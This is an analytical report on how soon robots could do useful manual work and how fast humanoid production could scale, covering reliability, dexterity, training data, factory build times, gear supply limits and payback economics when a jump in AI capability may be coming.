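Machines designed for one kind of work have a much longer record. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) describes the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded. They sorted more than 100 million packages in four years, at about seven seconds each, and they drop a package a few times an hour.

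| Robot and task | Speed | Reliability | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leju humanoids loading bearing parts | 35–40 seconds; a skilled worker takes about 15 | Over 98% success | At least half an hour |
| Aitu robot handling fabric | 20–30% of a person's efficiency | 97% success at separating one type of fabric | About six minutes, if each piece takes ten seconds |
| PIABOT G2 in an electronics plant | About 13 seconds a task | No errors in one eight-hour trial | Too few data |
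| PIABOT G2 tapping holes in seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best; a worker took about 18 | No figure given | Unknown |
| Physical Intelligence robot folding T-shirts and shorts | Up to 200 seconds | Over 90% success | About half an hour at the slowest permitted speed |
| Ambi machines sorting packages | About seven seconds | A few dropped packages an hour | About 15 to 20 minutes |

Ambi's machines fail more often per hour than the Leju humanoids, but they are much more productive because they handle about 500 packages an hour and a person can quickly deal with a dropped one. A robot can therefore be useful long before it can work alone. If each robot needs a minute of help every half hour, one person could in principle look after about thirty robots. But a robot that damages a part or stops the whole production line every half hour would be of little use.

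AGIBOT, a Chinese manufacturer, has proposed a measure that takes some of this into account. The measure, described in PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that each work 1,000 hours at 40 per cent of the benchmark would score 4,000 hours. Buyers would learn much more from that figure than from the number of robots shipped.

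### If AI could do every remote job

Binder argues that AGI would make robots useful almost automatically. An AGI could do every job that people can do remotely, including mechanical engineering and animation. Together, those jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning. An AI with all these skills could also operate machinery.

Binder does not think the machinery is the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century. But they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement, which was very expensive.

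Binder's main evidence is teleoperation. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. These machines did skilled work because a skilled person controlled them, and Binder expects AGI to take that person's place. He also doesn't think robots need very good hands. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories could also attach tools directly to robot arms instead of building hands to hold tools made for people.

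The argument is strong for AGI, but whether weaker AI would be enough remains open. Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. An AI could do most remote jobs and still be poor at real-time control or continual learning, which robots particularly need. If those skills come last, useful robots will arrive near the end of the window, even if AI has been writing software and doing research for years by then.

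Teleoperation is also better evidence that robots can do a job than that they can do it profitably. Binder says it was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so the machines did not have to match a worker's speed or cost. To compare human and AI control, Ai and colleagues asked ten experienced operators to fold shirts with a large industrial arm that none of them had used for that task. The operators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, and the AI model, which was trained without recordings of that arm folding laundry, succeeded 80 per cent.

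On that task, AI controlled the arm about as well as an expert did on a first attempt, which supports Binder. But the experts still failed nearly one time in five. They would presumably improve with practice, and so might an AGI, but the result suggests that an awkward arm does not immediately become reliable when a human-level mind controls it.

### Touch and dexterity

In the September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong data. His companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. He points out that most training data captures how a task looks and how the joints move, but hardly anything about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

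He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, though she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

Companies hope that enough data will produce dexterity, as it produced speech recognition and language models. Brooks replies that those successes depended on careful preparation of the data. Speech systems, for example, use methods from telephone engineering to split sound into short frames and frequency bands before learning begins. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. He adds that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

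Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the same general problem "a few-years-away problem". Nvidia sells chips for AI and robots, so Huang has a financial interest in being optimistic.

Physical Intelligence's results count against the strongest reading of Brooks's argument. Its espresso robot can press down coffee grounds and lock the filter holder into place using simple two-fingered grippers, with only cameras and readings of its joint and gripper positions to guide it. The company has also tested its models on what it calls Robot Olympics tasks, such as turning a shirt inside out. Brooks had cited a proposed robot Olympics, designed by his colleague Benjie Holson, as a list of things that any eight-year-old can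 do and humanoids cannot.

The match experiment supports both sides. Without her sense of touch, the woman was very slow, but she eventually lit the match, so good control can partly make up for poor sensing. A slow robot may still be worth having if it can work through the night.

Brooks's objection is strongest for parts that are small, flexible or irregular. City News Service reports that humanoids are not expected to assemble wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars, for at least another eight years. Tan Dapeng, an engineering professor interviewed by 潮新闻, says even screws are hard because the threads must line up and nuts vary slightly in size. Denain and Rivière think that work in warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing does not require full dexterity. Robots could find plenty of profitable work there, but an industry that grows without human labour would also have to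 make its own motors, wiring and electronics. It would need either robots with better hands or new products and factories that are easier for robots to work with.

### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that training on large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disputes how soon. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of in 2025 contained about one year of data. Collecting a comparable set for robots at that rate would take 100,000 years.

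He doubts that other sources can quickly fill the gap. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough.

The data gap has already narrowed. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a paper on Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a robot model whose developers report using more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, or over eleven years of data. If the largest collection grew tenfold every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about four years, though nobody knows whether companies could keep up that pace. A fleet of 100,000 robots working round the clock would produce that much in one year, but someone would first have to make the robots useful enough to buy.

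Robots may not need as much data as language models. They start from models that have already learned about objects and words from the web. Ai and colleagues also found that good labels let a robot learn from clumsy attempts that would otherwise make it worse. In their tests, removing the most varied fifth of the recordings hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This suggests that counting years of data exaggerates the gap between robots and language models in some ways, though a million similar recordings of a single job may add little to a robot's general ability.

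Goldberg proposes starting with machines that do a limited range of useful tasks and collect data as they work. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of recordings in four years, and the company used what it learned from sorting packages to help develop machines that stack them. He would combine learning with conventional engineering, in which each part of a system follows known geometry and physics and engineers can test it separately. According to The Robot Report, roboticists disagree sharply about whether to rely on such engineering or on collecting more data.

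Whether there is time to build useful robots before a steep jump in AI capability depends largely on whether customers will pay for the training data. If narrow robots are profitable, each sale helps train the next generation, and moderately capable AI may be enough to start the process. Otherwise, robot makers will depend on investors to fund years of teleoperation.

### Arms, vehicles and drones

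Robots can be useful without resembling people, and simpler kinds already work in large numbers. Fixed arms weld cars, four-legged robots inspect industrial sites, and drones fly in war zones. Waymo runs robot taxis in several American cities, and human operators remotely guide the cars through unfamiliar situations.

Fixed arms are often faster than humanoids. City News Service reports a best cycle time of ten seconds for an arm and at least 35 seconds for the Leju humanoids. But an arm set up for one part can't easily switch to another, which is why small factories that often change products still load machines by hand. Moderately capable AI could help by writing the control program for each new part and interpreting camera images. Renault alone already has 11,000 conventional industrial robots. If better software let existing arms do more jobs, factories could benefit without waiting for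 a new generation of robots, although many arms would also need cameras or different grippers.

Humanoid robots are more attractive in buildings designed for people. Rebuilding a car plant around conventional machines often costs more than the machines themselves, according to Centrum.cz. Renault plans to have ten humanoids working by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027, though it says human dexterity and speed of decision-making remain irreplaceable.

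### Human hands under AI direction

AI could also raise physical output by directing human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, predicts that this will happen before robots take over most manual work, because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could watch the job and tell them what to do next. It could also redesign the work of a whole factory or coordinate thousands of people on a large project.

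Forethought estimates that this could multiply physical output about tenfold. It attributes a factor of two to more productive individual workers, three to better-run firms, and another two to office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

For moderately capable AI, that estimate is too high. Office workers would move into manual jobs in large numbers only if AI had taken over most of their present work. Without them, the total falls to six. The factor of three depends on AI being able to make an average firm as productive as a top one. But top firms may also have better machines, products and locations, which advice can't provide. Workers may resist constant monitoring, and regulators may restrict it.

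Even a much smaller gain would help robot makers. If AI-directed crews could build and equip factories 50 per cent faster, a two-year project would take sixteen months. The recordings could also help train robots. Brooks cites a press report that Tesla already has workers wear cameras while they do simple tasks and uses the videos to train its Optimus humanoid. Using AI to direct workers would reach its limit once people were working as efficiently as they could, because a factory can produce more robots but not more workers.

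## How quickly could robots and factories be built?

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, manufacturers could probably be making millions of humanoids a year within three years. That would be an enormous increase, but billions of people do physical work, so the robots would replace only a small part of their labour. The most detailed estimate comes from Denain and Rivière, whose report for Epoch AI examines how fast output is growing now, how fast it has grown in past emergencies, and which parts would run out first.

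### Output today

In 2025 the world made far fewer humanoids than any other kind of robot in the report.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

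If all these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in that figure. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than from 500,000 to a million, and purchases for research or publicity are a poor guide to demand for useful robots. But hardly anyone has yet built highly automated production lines for humanoids, so manufacturers still have easy ways to speed up.

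Quadruped robots are a better guide, because customers already use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree, have brought prices more than 90 per cent below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Production of an old product can also speed up again. Output of robotic arms rose quickly in the 2010s, after a long plateau, as Chinese manufacturing expanded.

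Newer figures suggest that humanoid output is still growing fast, though perhaps a little more slowly than before. The market research firm Counterpoint also counted 16,000 humanoids for 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). It counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months.

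Other firms' counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ widely. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026). The gap matters less than it seems to because it amounts to about seven months of growth at the current rate.

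Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth in robot shipments to theme parks, shops and other public places, and says that robots in factories and warehouses are still on trial. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments, but "commercial" can include entertaining visitors. AGIBOT alone expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Another large source of demand is the "robot schools" that the Chinese government has set up to train AI for physical work, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* (2026). These sales don't show how quickly factories would order robots that could do a worker's job.

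### Past surges in demand

To estimate how manufacturers would respond to such orders, Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. They compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column shows the factor after the shock divided by the factor before it.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
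|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 (no growth) | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 (no growth) | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

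The estimated speed-up in the most comparable cases is 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold. Output of quadruped robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year. A speed-up in that range would raise growth to between 3.2-fold and about fivefold a year, so output would double every five to seven months instead of every ten.

The range leaves out rubber and drones. Rubber production grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and building the industry took four years even with huge sums of government money. Ukrainian drone makers achieved more than the small speed-up in world output suggests. They started in workshops rather than conventional factories and reached more than two million drones a year. Humanoid robots would be harder to start making in workshops because they have many more precisely made joints than drones.

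Robot production might grow faster or slower than in these examples. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, but few governments would order them to make warehouse robots. However, a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors would have a strong reason to pay for rapid expansion.

### Building the factories

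Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual there. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker, at six to ten months. Ford, for example, converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

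The number of factories and workers needed looks manageable. Building ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

The floor space estimate is less certain than it looks, because it is based on a factory's claimed capacity. Agility Robotics, an American company, says its RoboFab factory in Oregon could make 10,000 robots a year in 70,000 square feet, and Denain and Rivière assume it would manage 60 per cent of that. RoboFab actually makes only 150 to 500 a year, and at that rate the world would need at least twelve times as much floor space. Their assumption is still reasonable, since car factories already make about as many vehicles per square foot as Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory to make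 robots.

A bigger problem is the time a factory takes to get from its first robot to its planned output. In October 2026, for example, Tesla began making Optimus humanoids in Fremont, California, in space it had used for two of its car models. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that the company removed the old production lines in 46 days and had already installed most of the equipment for a line that could make up to a million robots a year. But about 10,000 components and production details still needed debugging. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. He expected to fix the remaining problems with the robot's design, reliability and lifespan by the end of 2027, and to supply outside customers only after that.

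Converting factories may be fast, but the wait for robots that customers can use is well over a year. A slow ramp-up adds to that delay, leaving less time to make robots in large numbers before a steep jump in capability.

Tesla has also missed earlier targets. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that the company planned to make 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Counterpoint's figures give Tesla just under 5 per cent of the 2025 total, or fewer than 800 robots. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla was making several hundred a week by September 2026, but that the hands were breaking and suppliers couldn't keep up. At 400 a week, Tesla would make about 21,000 in a year, less than half its 2026 target.

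Smaller companies can show dramatic growth with very few robots. The website CNMRA reports that Figure went from building one humanoid a day to one an hour in 120 days, and calls this a 24-fold increase in capacity. But Figure expected to build about 55 a week, so its line evidently does not run around the clock. If it had previously built one robot every day of the week, its output rose about eightfold.

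### The gears in the joints

Most parts of a robot are easy to get. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are also plentiful.

The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's basic design, six are planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in the thighs, for example, and four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year, so each type would limit production to about 500,000 such robots a year.

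| Component | Humanoids a year that present world supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (compact gears for joints such as wrists) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
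| Servo motors | About 4.5 million |

These limits assume that robot makers could buy the whole world's supply, but other machines use the same parts. Robot hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Existing gear makers may not be equipped to make such small reducers in large numbers. Warehouse robots could avoid much of this problem by using simple grippers.

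Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers much more easily than the supply of advanced chips. The gears need accuracy to within micrometres, not nanometres, and factories can make them without clean rooms. Chinese firms accept lower profits than the established Japanese suppliers and are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. They think it could rise 10 to 30 times if demand surges.

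Politics could also restrict supply. Musk named China's limits on exports of rare-earth magnets, which electric motors use, as one of Optimus's unsolved problems. Extra factories in the West would not help much if they could not get parts from China.

### A surge at the end of 2027

In a worked example that combines all this, Denain and Rivière suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when robots become able to do a wide range of manual jobs. They expect humanoid output to double every nine months and reach about 200,000 a year by then. Counterpoint's latest count is consistent with this. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would bring it to about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

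Output that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the surge multiplies that rate by 1.4 to 2.2, as in the wartime examples, output grows 3.5 to 5.5-fold a year. Three years of such growth would bring production to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of examples, and the smaller speed-up seen in drone production would give only about five million.

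Physical limits suggest lower numbers. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and the supply of gears would not improve much until after the first year. That leaves about two years of rapid growth instead of three.

| Yearly output by the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
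| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The upper figures for humanoids and quadrupeds probably can't both come true, because there wouldn't be enough planetary reducers (a type of gear) for both. Each quadruped in the report needs four. Ten million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds a year would need 120 million reducers, 40 times present output, and the report's most optimistic estimate is that output grows 30-fold.

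Without a surge, market analysts expect far fewer humanoids. For 2030, Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million, and the research firm IDC forecasts 750,000 after raising its previous figure by half. Bank of America expects 1.2 million a year, according to Fortune (2026). The bank also expected 90,000 in 2026, but Counterpoint's count was on track for only about 54,000. Even the lower end of Denain and Rivière's "clearly achievable" range exceeds these forecasts, and reaching it would depend on robots becoming much more useful soon.

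Most of the robots in the example would also be built late in the three years. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million, manufacturers would make about 7.5 million humanoids in total, but fewer than a million in the first eighteen months. If a steep jump in AI capability came in the middle of 2029, about seven eighths of the robots would not yet exist. The actual share would be higher, because companies would spend much of 2028 on construction.

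### Compared with the human workforce

If a billion people do physical work, 7.5 million humanoids would be fewer than one for every hundred of them, and Denain and Rivière put the number of such workers in the billions. Rivière made a similar point in a comment on *Laborers and Movers*, a forecast of employment in manual jobs on the prediction website Metaculus. He wrote that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots.

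A robot may do more or less work than one person. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day. Over a seven-day week, a robot three times slower would do about 47 hours' worth of human work, a little more than one full-time employee, while one ten times slower would do only 14 hours' worth. Robots good enough to cause a surge in demand would presumably be faster, but even if each did the work of three people, 7.5 million of them would replace only about 22 million workers.

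That would still be a very large industry. It might also be very profitable, since a firm can earn back the cost of a robot even if there are far fewer than a billion others. The small share matters more for the higher bar of an industry that can grow without human labour, because people would still be doing nearly all the mining, transport and construction at the end of 2030.

### What could make it faster or slower

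Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots. Including them would make the forecast growth faster, but only after companies had put the first few waves of capable robots to work. Forethought estimates that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Growth in the worked example is faster than that because a tiny industry can draw workers, steel and motors from a much larger economy. Robot labour would matter more as those supplies ran short.

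The forecast also assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion. A superintelligence might design robots with fewer scarce parts, or coordinate thousands of suppliers far better than any company can, so leaving it out also makes the forecast too slow. But this makes little difference to how many robots firms could build before superintelligence arrives. That number depends more on help from weaker AI, which could save more time on Western building projects than on Chinese ones that are already fast.

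Other assumptions make the forecast too fast. The report assumes unlimited money and that robot makers get the whole supply of scarce parts. Its timeline also begins with robots that already work well, whereas Tesla is installing a production line while still redesigning its robot's hands. Demand from AI data centres could raise the price of what robot factories need, as Christiano's forecast implies.

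Estimates that cover longer periods vary even more. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argues that manufacturers could make a billion robots a year within five years of robots becoming good enough to replace human workers. They would convert existing factories, especially car plants, which process a comparable amount of material. His argument shows that the world has enough heavy industry, but it doesn't address the supply of gears. If each robot had six planetary reducers, making a billion robots a year would take six billion reducers a year, 2,000 times present output. To reach that in five years, gear makers would have to double their output every five and a half months.

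At the slower end, a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest a pace in between. If humanoid output reached 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, total output would pass 100 million around 2034 and a billion around 2037 or 2038, about ten years after the surge.

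### What forecasters expect

Epoch AI published a set of forecasting questions with the report. By mid-October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 60 per cent chance that a government or organisation would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. Spending on that scale would make the worked example more realistic, but it would not make factories much faster to build. The forecasters also expected Chinese companies to supply about 67 per cent of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. Only 21 people answered the first question and 11 the second, so these forecasts deserve less weight than those from large groups.

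In an older Metaculus question outside Epoch's set, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected sales of humanoids for domestic tasks to total about 3.5 million before 2031. That is more than twice the total for all uses that IDC's forecast implies, so the forecasters either expected a surge or were too optimistic.

Metaculus forecasts of what robots will be able to do cast doubt on a surge in demand in 2027. The forecasters expected commercially available robots to be able to assemble IKEA furniture on their own in November 2029 and a personal computer in February 2030, and general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house in August 2032. A robot could be very useful in a warehouse without doing any of these things, but one that can't put together a bookcase is unlikely to be able to do most manual jobs. If the surge came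 in 2030 instead, manufacturers would start from a larger base but would not reach full speed until about 2032. However, the median for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030 in June 2026, so that forecast moved six months earlier in about four months.

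## Would the machines pay for themselves in time?

A robot that replaces well-paid labour day and night could pay for itself within weeks, but a slow one working a single shift could take two or three years. Buyers also have reasons to wait, because next year's robot may be cheaper or better, and a steep jump in AI capability could make this year's obsolete.

### From six weeks to three years

In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It saves $5,040 in a 168-hour week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. He defends the price by pointing out that humanoids use much the same parts as cars. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus.

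The result depends on everything going well at once. Each row of the table makes the example harder by adding one change to those above it.

| Change | Total cost | Saving per week | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | $30,000 | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
| The robot works one 40-hour shift a week | $30,000 | $1,200 | 25 weeks |
| Installation costs another $30,000 | $60,000 | $1,200 | 50 weeks |
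| The robot works at half human speed | $60,000 | $600 | 100 weeks |
| Power, repairs and supervision cost $5 an hour | $60,000 | $400 | 150 weeks |

Working hours make the biggest difference. In Binder's example, the robot works as many hours as four full-time workers, which is possible only if the factory has work for it at night and on weekends. Long hours can also make up for low speed. If a robot worked 20 hours a day, which Epoch AI considers possible, it would pay for itself in 43 weeks if it were three times slower than a person, and in 143 weeks if it were ten times slower. These figures include installation costs but not running costs.

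Payback times depend just as much on wages. Where labour costs $10 an hour instead of $30, the first four payback times triple. The robot in the last row would never pay for itself, because it would save $5 an hour in labour and cost $5 an hour to run.

Morgan Stanley puts the cost of a humanoid robot at about $200,000 today, far more than $30,000, and expects it to fall to $50,000 by 2050, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). At $200,000, even Binder's tireless robot would need 40 weeks to pay for itself. The same article gives a second-hand Citigroup forecast of payback in as little as 36 weeks in industry, six times Binder's figure for a $30,000 robot.

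### What sellers and trials report

Most published payback times for conventional robots come from companies that sell them. Standard Bots' *Robots for manufacturers* claims that a $40,000 arm replacing a $60,000-a-year operator pays for itself in eight to ten months. Recovering the price of the arm alone takes eight months, and Standard Bots says that installing a robot in a complicated workplace can cost up to $50,000, which would stretch the payback time to a year and a half. Universal Robots, another robot-arm maker, claims an average of six months, according to Motion and Mechatronics.

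These figures probably describe the jobs that suit robots best. Only a small minority of manufacturers use robots, partly because installing them takes money and specialist skills. If an ordinary factory could recover the cost of a robot in six months, many more factories would have bought them.

For humanoids in warehouses, the best figures come from Agility Robotics, which rents out its Digit robot. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) reports that Agility, in its material for investors, assumes a rent of about $8,500 a month and compares it with labour at about $30 an hour. At those prices, a customer saves money only if the robot does more than 283 hours of human work a month, or about 65 hours a week. Digit has been working eight-hour shifts at a bearing plant in South Carolina. Even at human speed, one such shift five days a week would provide only 40 hours. At half human speed, the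 robot would have to work almost 19 hours a day, every day, to break even.

Agility says that Digit costs it $10 to $12 an hour to run and that this could fall to $2 or $3 as production grows. Beer, whose firm invests in robotics, is cautious about these numbers because Agility is about to list on the stock market.

The factory trials described earlier look much worse as investments. ZhaoFeng's fifteen humanoids did about as much in a year as a skilled worker could do in 250 hours. Even at $30 an hour, far more than a Chinese factory worker earns, that is $7,500 of labour, or $500 per robot. At the same wage, the Figure robot's 1,250 hours at BMW would have replaced only $37,500 of labour, even if it had worked at full human speed. The companies were paying for experience and data, so these trials are weak evidence of what a mature robot would earn, but they show how much robots have to improve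 before a buyer could count on payback within a year or two.

### When it pays to wait

A payback time does not tell a buyer whether buying later would be better. For that, the buyer needs to compare a year's savings with what owning the robot costs over the same year. The robot is worth buying now if

yearly saving > price × (r + d + j)

where r is the interest rate, or what the money could earn elsewhere. The share of its value that the robot loses each year, through wear and the arrival of cheaper or better models, is d. The last term, j, is the yearly chance that a jump in AI makes the robot obsolete and therefore worthless.

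Suppose a robot costs $60,000 including installation and saves $30,000 a year, roughly as in the fourth row of the table. If the interest rate is 10 per cent, the robot loses half its value in a year, and there is no chance of a jump, owning it costs $60,000 × (0.10 + 0.50) = $36,000 a year. That is $6,000 more than it saves, so the firm should wait.

Comparing the cash each firm has left gives the same answer. A firm that waits has $66,000 after a year. It can then spend $30,000 on a robot as good as a year-old one bought at the start, which leaves it with $36,000. A firm that buys at once has an equally good robot after the year, but only $30,000.

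Equivalently, the payback time must be shorter than 1 ÷ (r + d + j) years. With interest at 10 per cent, the limits are as follows.

| Yearly loss of value | No chance of a jump | 10% chance a year | 30% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 17 months | 13 months |

The last column corresponds to Lifland's odds that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder. A firm that shared his view when the Automated Coder arrived would reject a robot with a two-year payback but would still buy one that paid for itself in six months. Binder's robot would be worth buying even if a jump looked almost certain, because it would earn back its price more than eight times in a year. As a jump came to look more likely, firms would therefore stop buying robots with slow paybacks long before they stopped buying the fastest ones.

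How fast robots lose value is hard to predict. Chinese four-legged robots cost roughly 90 per cent less than Boston Dynamics' models. If a robot's price fell by that much over five years, it would drop by about 37 per cent a year. Morgan Stanley's forecast for humanoids implies a fall of only about 6 per cent a year. In either case, wear would reduce a robot's value further.

The $60,000 robot would be worth buying if a second shift doubled its yearly saving to $60,000, or if its price were below $50,000. The firm might also be able to reuse part of the installation. If $30,000 of the cost went on safety barriers, wiring and software that the next robot can also use, only the other $30,000 loses half its value. The yearly cost of ownership then falls to $21,000, which is less than the $30,000 the robot saves on one shift.

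A software update that brought the robot up to full human speed would also double the saving. Firms that cannot find workers may gain more from each robot than the wage it saves, because they can fill orders they would otherwise turn down.

Customers can also avoid the risk of being stuck with an outdated robot by renting on a short contract and returning the robot if something better appears. But the risk then falls on the robot's owner. If the owner is Agility, it would be left with the old robots, so it has to charge enough rent to cover that possibility.

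If many customers delay buying robots, robot makers lose sales that would have brought in money and training data for the next model. The industry would then be smaller when the jump came. A widespread belief that the jump is near could slow robot production even if the belief were wrong.

### The factory has to pay off too

A robot factory can fail to recover its cost even if the robots it makes pay for themselves. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a factory that makes 10,000 robots a year and earns $5,000 on each, before counting the cost of the factory. At full output, the company recovers its money after four years. If the factory makes only a fifth as many robots, as might happen if customers delayed buying or gears ran short, the company needs twenty years.

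This can make the manufacturer more cautious than its customers. A laundry that buys one robot is betting on a year or two of work, whereas the manufacturer needs several years of strong sales after the factory opens. If the manufacturer charges more to get a quicker return, its customers save less and their payback time gets longer.

Other firms can reduce the risk by making robots in factories they already own. *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Humanoid has chosen Bosch to make its wheeled robots. Apptronik, an American humanoid company, has a similar partnership with the manufacturer Jabil, according to F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026). If a robot fails to sell, Bosch or Jabil may be able to use the space and workers for something else.

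### What would keep its value through a jump

The rule above assumes that a jump destroys an asset's entire value, but some assets would lose much less than others. A more accurate version multiplies j by the share of the asset's value that the jump destroys.

For a robot, that share could be large. A superintelligence might design a machine that costs a tenth as much, and nobody would pay much for the old one. But it might also write software that makes old robots far more capable, which would preserve some of their value or even increase it. A production line built around a particular robot's joints and hands faces the same risk.

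A factory building is more flexible. Denain and Rivière describe how car factories switched to military vehicles in the Second World War. Output of those vehicles fell sharply as soon as demand ended, but a large building with a strong floor, road access and a power supply can be used to make many products.

Power stations are an even safer investment, because almost anything a superintelligence might make needs electricity. A better energy technology could eventually undercut them, but replacing the existing supply would take time.

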